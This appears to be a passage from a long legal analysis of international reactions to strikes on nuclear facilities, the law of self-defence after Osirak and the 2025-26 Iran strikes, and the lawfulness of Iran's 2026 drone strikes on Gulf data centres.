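Iran is the hardest case for the safeguards explanation. Natanz and Fordow were declared, inspected sites, but the Board had just found Iran in noncompliance over undeclared material at other places. A defender of the explanation could say that inspections protect a state only if it also has a clean record, which Iraq had in 1981 and Iran lacked in 2025.

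This amendment is reasonable and probably explains some of the Board's reluctance to condemn the strikes. It does not explain why the 1980 and 1991 strikes were tolerated, since Iraq had no finding against it then either. To cover those cases, we would have to add that the rule applies only outside a war, and we would then have two conditions and only one condemnation to test them against. Some governments also did not think that Iran's record settled the matter. The joint statement by 21 Muslim-majority states in June 2025 relied on the bombed facilities being under safeguards.

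Speeches are better evidence than the table on this point, because governments gave their reasons in them. Ruys finds that states condemned the Osirak raid only partly because they saw no proof of an Iraqi weapons programme. Iraq's good standing with inspectors made it easier to condemn Israel, but many states also rejected Israel's broad reading of self-defence, an objection that would have applied to a secret reactor too.

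### An existing war

The presence of a war explains the responses rather better. The bodies in the table condemned none of the three strikes that clearly took place during one. The best comparison is between Iran's raid on Tuwaitha in 1980 and Israel's in 1981. Both hit the same research centre, with the same safeguards and the same clean record, so none of these factors can explain why the responses differed.

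However, we cannot conclude that the war explains the different reactions, because any of several other differences between the raids could have mattered as much. Iran's raid did minor damage, while Israel's destroyed the reactor. Israel announced its raid, while responsibility for Iran's was in doubt. Iraq also took its complaint about the Israeli raid to every international body that would hear it, and seems to have raised the Iranian raid with none of them.

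The explanation also fails for al-Kibar, which Israel bombed when it was not fighting Syria. The IAEA's members have repeatedly criticised Russia over Zaporizhzhia, so being at war does not guarantee silence from other states. For Iran in 2025, Israel and its critics disagreed about whether a war was already under way, so entering a plain "yes" in that cell means accepting the attackers' description of events.

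### Vetoes and alliances

The American veto is the most obvious reason the Council did not condemn the strikes on Iran. But a veto alone explains little in the other cases. In 1981 the United States, Israel's closest ally, could have vetoed the resolution condemning the Osirak strike, but voted for it. Neither Iran nor Iraq had a veto, yet the Council did not condemn Iran for its 1980 strike on Iraq's reactor or Iraq for its strikes on Iran's reactors from 1984.

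A broader version of this explanation is that states condemn their adversaries and excuse their friends. This fits the reactions to the 2025 strikes on Iran, but not the reactions to Iran's own raid on Tuwaitha in 1980. Iran was then holding American diplomats hostage and had few friends among the major powers, so we would expect the raid to have drawn much more criticism than it did.

Karimi's reading of the Security Council's meeting on 13 June 2025, when Israel was attacking alone, suggests that even then the veto was not the only obstacle to a resolution condemning the attack. A resolution needs nine votes, and he lists five members that called the attack inconsistent with international law (Russia, China, Algeria, Pakistan and Guyana). Sierra Leone, which objected to the American bombing nine days later, would make six. Six other members (Britain, France, Denmark, Greece, Panama and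 Somalia) either invoked Israel's right of self-defence or stressed the danger from Iran's programme.

This count is only a rough guide. Some members may have spoken mildly because they expected a veto, and a negotiated text might have won over a few more, as it did in 1981. Still, the critics were well short of the nine votes a resolution needs, so we should not assume that one would have passed without the prospect of a US veto.

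The IAEA should provide a clearer test because no state has a veto there, but the United States can influence it in other ways, such as by suspending budget payments, as it did in 1982. The Board's failure to condemn the strikes on Iran could therefore reflect Iran's record, American influence or both.

### Complaints and admissions

An attacked state usually has to ask for a condemnation to get one. Iraq said nothing about the 1980 raid and made no known complaint about the bombing of Tuwaitha in 1991, when its ambassador said that it would tell the IAEA nothing about its safeguarded material while the air attacks continued. In its letters of September 2007, Syria did not mention what Israel had hit or ask for a Council meeting. None of these strikes brought a condemnation.

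Iran complained for years about the attacks on Bushehr and has complained again since 2025, but this was not enough to secure condemnation. Its standing may have been part of the reason. At the 1985 NPT review conference, delegates argued at length about Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak and only briefly about Iraq's recent attacks on Bushehr. Iraq wanted the conference to condemn Israel, and Iran wanted the text to cover Iraq's attacks as well. The two countries settled for attaching their statements to the final document.

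The victim's conduct can depend on the reactor's status, though, because governments complain when they expect a sympathetic hearing. Syria had an illegal reactor to hide, so the reactor's lack of safeguards may have affected the outcome by keeping Syria quiet. Comparing Osirak with al-Kibar therefore cannot show whether the reactor's status or the victim's conduct mattered more. In both cases, Israel was the attacker, it had the same ally on the Council, the reactor was not running, and Israel was not in an active war with the target country. But inspections, the victim's complaint and Israel's willingness to explain itself all differed between the two.

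Israel's secrecy about its 2007 strike on al-Kibar probably reduced the number of protests. In 2025, by contrast, the states that attacked Iran gave legal reasons, Iran demanded action and dozens of governments took a position. Yet neither case ended in a condemnation. Openness seems to affect how many governments speak more than it affects what the Council or the IAEA does. The Council can also condemn a strike that nobody has claimed, as it did in May 2026 after the drone strike on the Barakah plant in the Emirates.

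### What seven cases can support

The record is more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them, because a single counterexample disproves a simple rule. Neither safeguards at the facility nor a determined complaint guarantees condemnation. A strike can also escape condemnation when the attacker and its allies have no veto.

It is much harder to say what does produce a condemnation, because the table contains only one. In 1981 the site was inspected, Iraq's record was clean, Iraq and Israel were not fighting a war, Israel admitted the raid, Iraq pressed its case, and the United States was willing to vote against its ally. No other case in the table has all of these features, so we can't tell how many of them were needed for the Council to condemn the strike.

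The cases are also not independent. Iraq or Iran was the victim in six of the table's seven rows, and Israel took part in four of the attacks. Percentages would be meaningless, and so would a forecast of whether the next strike on an inspected reactor will be condemned. I think a clean safeguards record helps a victim mainly by depriving other governments of an excuse to stay out, but I base this more on what those governments said in 1981 than on the pattern in the table.

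### How often governments decide to strike

A larger set of cases would help, but the best-known one does not record how other governments reacted, so it cannot show which strikes they condemned. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) used it to study when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons between 1941 and 2000.

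The strikes in the table are a small part of a longer history. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials, starting with Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway. He also describes many attacks that states planned or considered but never carried out. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, President Kennedy considered attacking China's nuclear programme, and the Soviet Union asked for American help to strike a South African plant in the 1970s.

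Most attacks on nuclear facilities took place during wars. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps found only two peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli raids on Osirak in Iraq and al-Kibar in Syria, so adding their other cases to the table would not help separate the explanations for the different reactions to these two. Two American operations against Iraq might be more useful. In January 1993 the United States fired missiles at an enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors, and in December 1998 it and Britain bombed a site with machine tools for making centrifuges. Iraq's compliance record was by then as poor as Iran's in 2025, but the Security Council resolutions that followed the Gulf War make the comparison difficult.

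Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a history of violent conflict between two countries makes an attack more likely. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, FORRT's entry in a catalogue of replication studies, reports that other researchers obtained the same estimate from the original data and code. Their result confirms the calculation but does not confirm the judgments about which plans were serious enough to include. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. The two countries exchanged missile fire in 2024, the year before Israel attacked.

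Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* finds no major expansion in military action, but early signs of a trend towards it. It also covers sabotage, assassination and cyberattacks, which are even less useful for studying condemnation because the attacker often stays hidden and other governments may have nobody to condemn.

The dataset bears more directly on whether the prospect of condemnation deters states from attacking. In a working paper on the same data, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) challenged the view that it does, finding that states accept serious consequences when they think a rival's bomb would be a serious threat. Yet Fuhrmann reports that India dropped its plans to bomb Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because officials feared that "the international community would condemn us". The two findings are compatible because India counts as having seriously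 considered a strike, whatever made it stop. Fear of condemnation could easily stop a state at the last moment without showing up in a measure that combines plans with attacks.

George W. Bush had a similar fear in 2007, when Israel's Prime Minister asked him to bomb al-Kibar. He wrote in his memoir that attacking a sovereign country with "no warning or announced justification" would cause severe blowback. Israel then attacked that way and met almost no blowback, though an American raid might have had a different reception.

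## Whether the strikes have changed the law of self-defence

A state can escape condemnation for an unlawful strike, so the lack of formal condemnations does not show what the law now permits. The law of self-defence has changed only if governments have come to accept that it allows such strikes. Some lawyers think the law hasn't changed since 1981 and that the strikes broke it. Others think that an attack now counts as imminent when a state has its last chance to prevent it, that an exception is forming for nuclear weapons programmes, or that the ban on force is weakening. We can test each view by checking whether governments have said what we would expect if it were right.

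### How a customary rule changes

A customary rule changes in the same way as it forms. The conclusions annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) require a general practice that states accept as law. For a new right to bomb nuclear programmes, many states would have to carry out or back such strikes because they thought the law allowed them. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) said that it could not find a customary rule merely because states declared that one existed, and that practice had to confirm the rule.

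A state usually has to break an old rule before a new one can replace it, so the first step towards a new rule looks just like a breach. The ICJ explained in *Nicaragua* that a rule survives occasional violations if states generally treat them as violations rather than as signs of a new rule. A state that defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within the rule therefore confirms the rule, the court said, even if the defence is a bad one.

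Israel pleaded self-defence for the Osirak raid and for both campaigns against Iran, and the United States did the same in 2025 and 2026. On the Court's reasoning, these pleas confirmed the ban on force, because a state that claims an exception accepts the rule, but they did not settle how far self-defence extends. The Court also accepted that a state's reliance on a new right might help to change the law if other states shared its view in principle. So we have to look at how other states responded to the wider claims of self-defence.

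### The Charter's text and the rank of the rule

The ban on force is harder to change than most customary rules, partly because it is also written in a treaty. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence if an armed attack "occurs", and amending the Charter takes two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. But states can also change how they read a treaty without amending it. Karimi points out that under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states' later practice counts towards a treaty's meaning.

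Practice has changed how the Charter is read before. Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, which seems to mean that all five must vote in favour. In practice the Council lets a resolution pass when one of them abstains, and the ICJ accepted this reading in 1971 because UN members had generally accepted it. UN members have never generally accepted a wider reading of Article 51, on self-defence. At the 2005 World Summit, two years after the invasion of Iraq, they declared that the Charter's existing provisions were sufficient to deal with the full range of threats to peace.

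The other obstacle is that most lawyers consider the ban on force peremptory, which means that states cannot agree to waive it between themselves as they can an ordinary customary rule. The ban on genocide has the same status. Only another peremptory rule can replace a peremptory rule, so a new right to strike would need far broader acceptance than an ordinary customary rule does, and determined opposition from a large group of states would probably prevent it.

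Karimi adds that states must not recognise as lawful a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm, and concludes that they cannot cite earlier unlawful strikes as precedents for later ones. Taken literally, this would mean that practice could hardly ever change the rule, because no state could rely on the first departures from it.

Nobody has settled how a peremptory norm changes. *Change of Peremptory Norms of General International Law (Jus Cogens)*, a European Society of International Law paper, notes that the International Law Commission did not address the question in its 2022 conclusions on peremptory norms. Hungary's delegate complained that year that the draft conclusions gave no guidance on reviewing such norms, according to the United Nations summary of the debate.

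It is also uncertain which rule on the use of force is peremptory. In 1966 the International Law Commission gave the Charter's law on the use of force as a conspicuous example of a peremptory rule. The non-exhaustive list it adopted in 2022 includes only one rule on the use of force, the prohibition of aggression, which may not cover every unlawful use of force.

Either way, the peremptory status of the prohibition on force is less of an obstacle to reading imminence more loosely than to creating a new exception, because self-defence is already part of the rule.

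### The case that nothing has changed

State reactions suggest that the strikes have not changed the law of self-defence. States from different regions still call such strikes unlawful. Those that condemned the strikes on Iran in legal terms include Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and, in 2026, Spain and the members of the African Union. Hardly any government besides the attackers has argued that Article 51 permitted the strikes.

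The agreement is weaker than it was over Osirak, however. Karimi finds that a once consistent practice has fragmented, and sees possible early signs of a new rule that is still far from settled. This division favours the existing law, because a new right to strike would need general acceptance by states. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, for example, the ICJ declined to find that states accepted a customary ban on using them, because states were profoundly divided.

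The law of self-defence has survived the strikes, but it was never entirely clear. In 1981, after the Osirak strike, Spain thought that self-defence required an actual armed attack, while Britain left room for force against an imminent one. States still disagreed on this point in the debates on Iran.

### Whether imminence now means a last chance

The case that the law has loosened begins with terrorism. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published sixteen principles on self-defence against armed groups. He proposed judging imminence by several factors:

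- the nature and immediacy of the threat;
- the probability of an attack;
- whether the attack would be part of a continuing pattern;
- the harm it would probably cause;
- whether the defender is likely to have another chance to act effectively with less collateral harm.

The last factor introduces the idea of a closing window, but Bethlehem did not treat it as sufficient by itself. He issued the principles on his own responsibility, but said that detailed discussions with government and military lawyers from several states had informed them (quoted in Wilmshurst and Wood's 2013 reply). The principles are therefore evidence of how some officials were thinking, but not of any state's official position.

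Brian Egan, the State Department's Legal Adviser, set out a list of factors similar to Bethlehem's in April 2016, and the British and Australian attorneys general, Jeremy Wright and George Brandis, adopted Bethlehem's factors in speeches in early 2017. Australia also said that a state may act if an attacker is clearly committed to launching an armed attack and the victim will otherwise lose its last opportunity to defend itself effectively.

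These statements are good evidence of *opinio juris* because the three governments were describing the law in general terms, though all three were fighting Islamic State at the time and so had an interest in a flexible rule. Their position helps Israel less than it may seem. Under the Australian wording, the approaching loss of the last chance to act justifies force only if the adversary is already committed to an attack, and US intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that Iran had not even decided to build a bomb. Wright also repeated the long-standing British view that the law does not permit a strike against a more remote threat.

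The strikes on Iran would have loosened the rule further only if other governments had said that Israel lawfully used its last chance to stop an attack. Israel made that argument, but the three governments that had done most to loosen the rule in public did not rely on the looser version when they discussed Iran. Britain refused to say whether the American strikes of 2025 were legal, and Australian ministers supported them without answering that question. The United States did not call an Iranian attack imminent in its 2025 letter, and in 2026 its Legal Adviser argued that there was no need to assess imminence at all.

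Karnavas instead argues that state practice has long diverged from the doctrine and that the raids on Osirak and al-Kibar were "quietly vindicated". But states can be relieved at the result of an attack without accepting that it was lawful, and the Security Council has never withdrawn its finding on Osirak.

Lawyers disagree even about which view of anticipatory self-defence prevails. Karimi thinks most scholars require an actual attack, and says the ICJ confirmed this requirement in the *Oil Platforms* case. But the United States claimed in that case that Iran had already attacked it, so the Court did not have to rule on self-defence against a future attack. The Court had left that question open in *Nicaragua*, and did so again in a 2005 judgment on Uganda's intervention in the Congo.

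The better view is that a state may use force to stop an attack that its adversary is committed to launching, if nothing else will stop it. Several governments have publicly claimed this right, and the High-level Panel of 2004 endorsed it. Even some critics of the strikes on Iran argued that no attack was imminent, rather than that imminence was irrelevant. The right is still contested, because the Non-Aligned Movement has opposed such extensions of self-defence and many states have said nothing. The strikes on nuclear sites have done little to strengthen or weaken it. There is no comparable support for a right to strike because an adversary may soon acquire a dangerous capability.

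### An exception for nuclear weapons programmes

A narrower claim is that states may now bomb the nuclear weapons programme of a state that has broken its non-proliferation commitments. Such a rule would avoid the argument about whether an attack was imminent. For it to exist, governments would have to say that a safeguards breach gives other states a right to use force, and none of the letters defending the strikes on Iran rests on that ground. Australia's foreign minister cited the IAEA's noncompliance finding but declined to say that the strikes were legal.

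There is also too little state practice to establish an exception for strikes that follow a noncompliance finding. Of the main Israeli and American strikes on reactors and enrichment plants since 1981, only those on Iran followed such a finding, so the exception would be based on the treatment of a single country. After the finding against Iran, the BRICS leaders and 21 Muslim-majority governments said that attacking safeguarded facilities breaks international law.

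Karimi objects that the law of state responsibility does not provide for punishment. A state that breaks its obligations must stop, repair the harm and, if necessary, give assurances that it will not do so again. He draws a comparison with Ukraine's case against Russia, which had claimed to be stopping a genocide. In a 2022 order, the ICJ doubted that the Genocide Convention lets a state use force on another's territory for that purpose. Karimi reasons that a breach of the NPT, which is far less serious than genocide, cannot justify force either. The order was provisional and concerned a different treaty, but the comparison is fair.

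The crossroads essay in Just Security considers whether Iran broke the June 2025 ceasefire by rebuilding its missile and nuclear programmes, a related argument that Israel had not made. Its writers knew of no binding promise by Iran not to rebuild these programmes.

Older cases do not fill the gap. In 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba to keep out Soviet nuclear missiles, although some of its lawyers argued that it could lawfully destroy the missiles already there. It justified the blockade with a resolution of the Organization of American States rather than claiming anticipatory self-defence. The crisis was the strongest candidate for a claim of self-defence against nuclear weapons as such, because the weapons existed and were within range of American cities.

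### Iraq in 2003

The invasion of Iraq is the largest use of force by states that feared another state's weapons programmes, and Karimi calls it the most significant precedent for a new exception. The United States argued in its September 2002 National Security Strategy that states had to adapt the idea of imminence to weapons an enemy could easily hide and use without warning. That month President George W. Bush told the General Assembly that Iraq could build a nuclear weapon within a year if it obtained fissile material. Karimi counts at least 37 states that joined the American operation.

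This evidence is limited because Britain and Australia based their legal case for the invasion on Security Council resolutions, not on the American strategy. They told the Council that Iraq had breached the 1991 ceasefire terms, and that the breach revived the authority to use force that the Council had given the coalition in 1990. The United States relied mainly on the same argument, though it also said it was defending itself against the threat from Iraq. Lord Goldsmith, the British Attorney General, had privately advised his government that international law did not recognise a right to use force against a threat that was not imminent.

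The argument that Council resolutions authorised the invasion was weak. Resolution 1441 of November 2002 gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and said the Council would assess reports of any further breach. The Council made no decision on any such breach before the invasion began, and IAEA inspectors had found no evidence of banned nuclear activities. Still, Britain and Australia relied on Council authorisation, which is a recognised exception to the ban on the use of force. Under the ICJ's reasoning in *Nicaragua*, relying on an exception tends to confirm the rule, even if the exception doesn't apply.

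Only a few of the countries Karimi counts sent troops to fight in the invasion itself. Many of the others arrived during the occupation, for which the Security Council authorised a multinational force in October 2003. France, Germany and Russia opposed the war. The invasion is a clear example of state practice of preventive force, but it is much weaker evidence that states accept such force as lawful.

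### Illegal but legitimate

By 2026 some supporters of the war on Iran had stopped trying to justify it under Article 51. The crossroads essay describes two ways to defend such a war without claiming that it meets legal requirements.

The first is to call the war illegal but legitimate. The phrase comes from NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, which the Security Council had not authorised but many governments thought necessary to protect the people of Kosovo. For Iran, the supposed just causes are preventing a nuclear weapon, containing a dangerous government and allowing a better one to replace it. The essay also mentions the West African interventions in Liberia and Sierra Leone in the 1990s, which the Council approved afterwards, though it has not approved the war on Iran.

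Belgium's record shows the difference between legal and political support. When Yugoslavia sued Belgium at the ICJ in 1999 over NATO's bombing, Belgium argued that the bombing was a humanitarian intervention compatible with Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. Other states could accept or reject that legal claim. In 2026 Belgium's foreign minister excused the attack on Iran without claiming that it was lawful. A later attacker can cite the 1999 argument as a legal opinion, though a controversial one, but cannot cite the minister's remark that way.

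The usual objection to calling a strike illegal but legitimate is that leaders disagree about what is morally justified. One government may think it has a duty to remove a murderous regime, while another thinks it has a duty to remove that government. The ban on force is useful partly because states can agree on it without first agreeing about whose cause is just. Anyone who calls a strike illegal but legitimate concedes that it broke the law as it stands, though admitting this gap between law and morality may prompt states to reform the law.

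### The right of self-preservation

The second argument is that no law can require a state to accept its own destruction. In the nineteenth century, many lawyers thought a state's right to preserve itself came before its other obligations, and governments used this right to justify preventive attacks and interventions in neighbouring countries. Most lawyers think the *Caroline* formula limited this right and the Charter replaced it. The crossroads essay suggests that Israel has implicitly revived it, because Iran has called for Israel's destruction for decades and the Council has not removed the danger.

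The paper sees a trace of the old right in the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court could not decide whether using them would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. But the Court was discussing which weapons a state might use when already acting in self-defence. It did not say that a threat to survival creates a right of self-defence where none existed.

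The essay itself describes the doctrine as highly problematic, because any state could abuse it. Iran could have invoked it in 2026, after the United States and Israel killed its Supreme Leader and encouraged Iranians to overthrow their government. If a state's survival overrides the law, Iran would not have had to show that its missile attacks on Gulf states were lawful self-defence.

Sa'ar wrote to the Council of an existential threat but said that Israel was acting in accordance with international law, so Israel was not claiming a right above the law. Even if it had openly relied on self-preservation, it would not have been claiming that the law had changed. The doctrine of self-preservation treats survival as a right that either lies outside the law or has been part of Article 51's "inherent" right since 1945, and neither version depends on what states have done or accepted since Osirak.

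### Whether the ban is losing its hold

In the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* (2026), the international lawyer Davit Khachatryan argues that breaches do not invalidate the law, since otherwise no legal system could function. He is more worried about American allies, whose vague or supportive statements, he says, legitimise the theory that a state may attack another based solely on its own judgement that the other is developing a threatening capability.

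Such statements may make the next attack easier, but a government does not accept a legal theory just because it avoids the legal question. Khachatryan also accuses the United States of abandoning "any pretense of legal compliance", but in March and April 2026 the US government sent the Security Council an Article 51 letter and published a long legal defence of the war.

The American raid on Venezuela in January 2026 is stronger evidence for his view. According to the Center for International Policy, the administration relied on a 1989 Justice Department opinion that domestic law does not require the president to comply with the UN Charter. That opinion concerns the president's powers under American law and does not release the United States from its obligations to other states.

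Governments still treat the ban as binding. They continue to justify their attacks, and none has said that the ban no longer applies to it. Merz came closest in 2026, when he played down the law's effect, but he did not say that Germany or any other state was free to attack. States also still invoke the ban when they are attacked, as the Gulf monarchies did against Iran.

People have predicted the death of the prohibition on force since at least 1970, when the American lawyer Thomas Franck published "Who Killed Article 2(4)?". The Security Council still quoted that provision of the UN Charter when it condemned Israel in 1981. If the prohibition were losing authority, the change would probably appear first in how governments defend their own attacks. Israel offered no legal defence of the al-Kibar raid for more than a decade, but it has defended both of its campaigns against Iran to the Council.

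## Data centres struck in the Gulf war of 2026

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. AWS rents computing power and storage to businesses and governments. A drone strike in Bahrain the same morning damaged a third AWS site. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls these strikes the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

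Whatever the merits of Iran's claim to self-defence, whether it could aim at a data centre is a question for humanitarian law.

### What Iran hit and what failed

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", separate clusters of data centres, so that if one fails the others can take over. According to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026), the March strikes impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, too many for the backups to work. Three large Emirati banks, the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, and the ride-hailing platform Careem reported outages.

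AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption that week as localised and limited compared with the worldwide outages that software faults have caused. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS admitted on 15 September that it could not recover data held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of the Emirati zones. AWS said most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

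It is still unclear what Iran was aiming at in Bahrain. AWS said only that a drone had struck close to its facility. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. If Iran was aiming at a lawful target nearby, the damage to the data centre was incidental, and the question is whether it was excessive. A strike aimed at the data centre would count as an attack on it even if it missed. According to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*, the Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supports the American military. That makes it more likely that Iran aimed at the data centre and missed, though armies sometimes claim accidental hits as intended.

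The attacks continued in April, when a second zone in Amazon's Bahrain region failed, taking the whole region offline, and the Guard claimed to have hit a data centre linked to Oracle in Dubai, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. In July the Guard said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain. Bloomberg compared the Guard's photographs with European satellite images and confirmed damage at two sites, Zallaq and Askar, but not its extent, according to Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon*.

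Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* reports that Iranian media presented the July attack as retaliation for the strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear plant. But the conflict monitor ACLED, cited by Clubic, dates the first July strike on Askar to 18 July, the day before the attack on Darkhovin. Even if the July attack was retaliation, an attack on a power station does not make somebody else's data centre a military objective.

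Iranian officials have threatened many more sites. In late March the Guard named 18 companies as potential targets, including the Emirati AI firm G42 (EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure*, 2026). In a CNN interview published on 30 November, Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's security chief, said Iran would target American-owned data centres in the region if the United States resumed the war (CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes*).

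Iran's enemies may also have struck data centres. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, an article for the blog Opinio Juris, state that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March. SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Beirut, attributes this to civil society reports and adds that one was reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard. A strike on a data centre that ran the Guard's own systems would be much easier to justify legally than a strike on a commercial one, but too little is known about either building to judge.

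### Whether the buildings were military objectives

To be a military objective under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The same definition binds Iran as customary law.

The fullest analysis is *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt in Just Security. They explain that whether a data centre contributes to military action depends on its use, meaning what it does now, and its purpose, meaning what it will do. A centre that processes military intelligence or runs AI for choosing targets plainly contributes, while one that only stores park rangers' personnel files does not.

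Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon are not enough to make its data centres lawful targets, because the building itself has to serve the military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran*, a March statement on the strikes across the Gulf, likewise rejects the idea that American ownership makes a company a legitimate target. Iranian state media argued more specifically that the American military was using Anthropic's AI model Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. But Moffet and Travers count over 900 AWS data centres in more than 50 countries, so even if the claim is true, it does not show that the buildings that were struck were used for this work.

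Having trained a model before the war would not make a data centre a target either, according to Klonowska and Schmitt. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer at Harvard, took a similar view when The Intercept asked him about an Amazon site in Indiana that helped to build Claude, an AI model that American forces reportedly used in the war. He said such a site could be a target if it was currently training a model used in military operations, for example by refining how the model classifies objects.

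There is very little public evidence that armed forces used the Gulf sites. American rules require cloud contractors to keep military data inside the United States or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorises otherwise. Klonowska and Schmitt know of no such authorisation for the Gulf. Microsoft and Amazon also run cloud regions reserved for the Pentagon, and Microsoft's are in Iowa and Virginia.

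The storage rule does not exclude every military use. Armed forces that need quick answers from an AI system want its computers close to the fighting, because distance causes delay. Klonowska and Schmitt therefore think that if the American military used the Gulf centres at all, it was probably to run AI rather than to store files. Emirati or Bahraini forces could also have been customers, and their military work could count too, because Iran's bombardment had started an armed conflict with both countries.

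But Iran had to establish this before it attacked. Iranian state television said the aim was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but an army may not bomb a building to find out what it is used for. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must presume civilian use. RUSI's researchers think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the centres were doing military work. They suggest other motives, including frightening investors away from the Gulf and disrupting daily life, neither of which is a military advantage in the legal sense.

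The July strikes raise a further problem because AWS's Bahrain region had been offline since April. It is hard to see what definite advantage Iran stood to gain unless it had reason to think that military equipment at Zallaq and Askar was still running or would soon return to service.

Lawyers disagree about how confidently the strikes can be called unlawful. Moffet and Travers call them "likely war crimes". Klonowska and Schmitt say that the strikes were unlawful if the centres were neither in military use nor almost certain to be, but that public information does not allow a definitive judgment. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) says that there can be a serious case for targeting a data centre, but that the public record does not establish one for these centres.

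Based on what is publicly known, the March strikes on the Emirati sites were probably unlawful, because Iran seems to have acted on a guess. A war crime also requires criminal intent, which Human Rights Watch describes as acting deliberately or recklessly. Bombing on a guess may well be reckless, but a prosecutor would need to know what information Iran's commanders had when they chose the targets.

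In 1898, during the Spanish-American War, the American navy cut a British company's telegraph cables off Cuba, and in 1923 an arbitral tribunal refused the company compensation. Abuwasel treats this as a precedent and expects private claims against Iran to fail too. But the company's concessions obliged it to carry Spanish official messages, which clearly linked it to the enemy. Iran has not shown a comparable link for the data centres it hit.

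### Military and civilian users in one building

Suppose one hall of a data centre runs targeting software for an army and the other nine serve banks and clinics. On the prevailing view, the whole building is a military objective, because a drone strike on one hall might also damage the others. The dispute is about whether the attacker must still count the other nine halls as civilian when weighing the harm.

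The United States and Israel say that an attacker striking a data centre used by an army must consider people in and around the building and damage to its neighbours, but not the civilian servers inside. The ICRC would have the attacker count those servers as civilian damage as well. The American and Israeli view leaves banks and clinics with servers in the building very little protection, and their owners may never learn that an army uses the same building.

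Moffet and Travers go further than the ICRC. They argue that even a centre with real military users may be unlawful to attack, because a bomb cannot separate military servers from civilian ones and would therefore be indiscriminate. They rely on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, which objects to crippling a mostly civilian data centre when a more precise cyberattack could reach the military servers. This reasoning does not easily apply to a drone strike. If the building as a whole is a military objective, an attack on it does have a specific target, and the civilian losses are better assessed under the proportionality rule.

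### What counts as harm to civilians

When attackers weigh civilian harm against military gain, they usually think mainly about harm from the blast. A data centre usually has few people in it, and most of the harm from striking one comes from the loss of the services it runs.

Only some of that harm counts. A death counts if the attacker could have foreseen it, for example when a hospital loses its records and gives a patient the wrong drug, or when a dispatch system fails and an ambulance never comes. Klonowska and Schmitt say that mere inconvenience does not count, so the loss of access to bank accounts in Dubai would count only if it led to something like severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of a service counts when it has no physical effects.

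An attacker also has to foresee these effects without knowing who the customers are, since cloud companies do not publish customer lists. This should make an attacker more careful, particularly in a city like Dubai, which runs many public services on AI and therefore on data centres. Moffet and Travers add that software now manages water supplies, and humanitarian law separately protects objects that civilians need to survive.

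Backups affect both the military advantage of striking a data centre and the civilian harm expected from it. UNIDIR says that copies elsewhere should not affect whether destroying a particular centre offers a definite military advantage. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that the centre can still be a target, but say the advantage is smaller, so it justifies less civilian harm. Civilian backups make a strike easier to justify, because they reduce the harm an attacker should expect from hitting one building. That reasoning fails when an attacker hits several zones in the same region, as Iran did.

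AWS's permanent losses raise the question of whether data is itself an "object". Those who deny it usually say that an object must be visible and tangible. On that view, an attacker has to count the wrecked servers but not the files on them, even if a server held the only copy of a clinic's records. The ICRC's approach to shared buildings would protect civilians much better if data counted too. But military data could then be a target in its own right, and UNIDIR asks whether an army could destroy part of a data centre to reach it.

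Whether data counts as an object matters more for hacking, which can erase files and leave the machines intact. A drone strike that burns down a server hall destroys physical objects under any definition, so the only dispute is how much weight to give the loss.

### Precautions by the attacker and the defender

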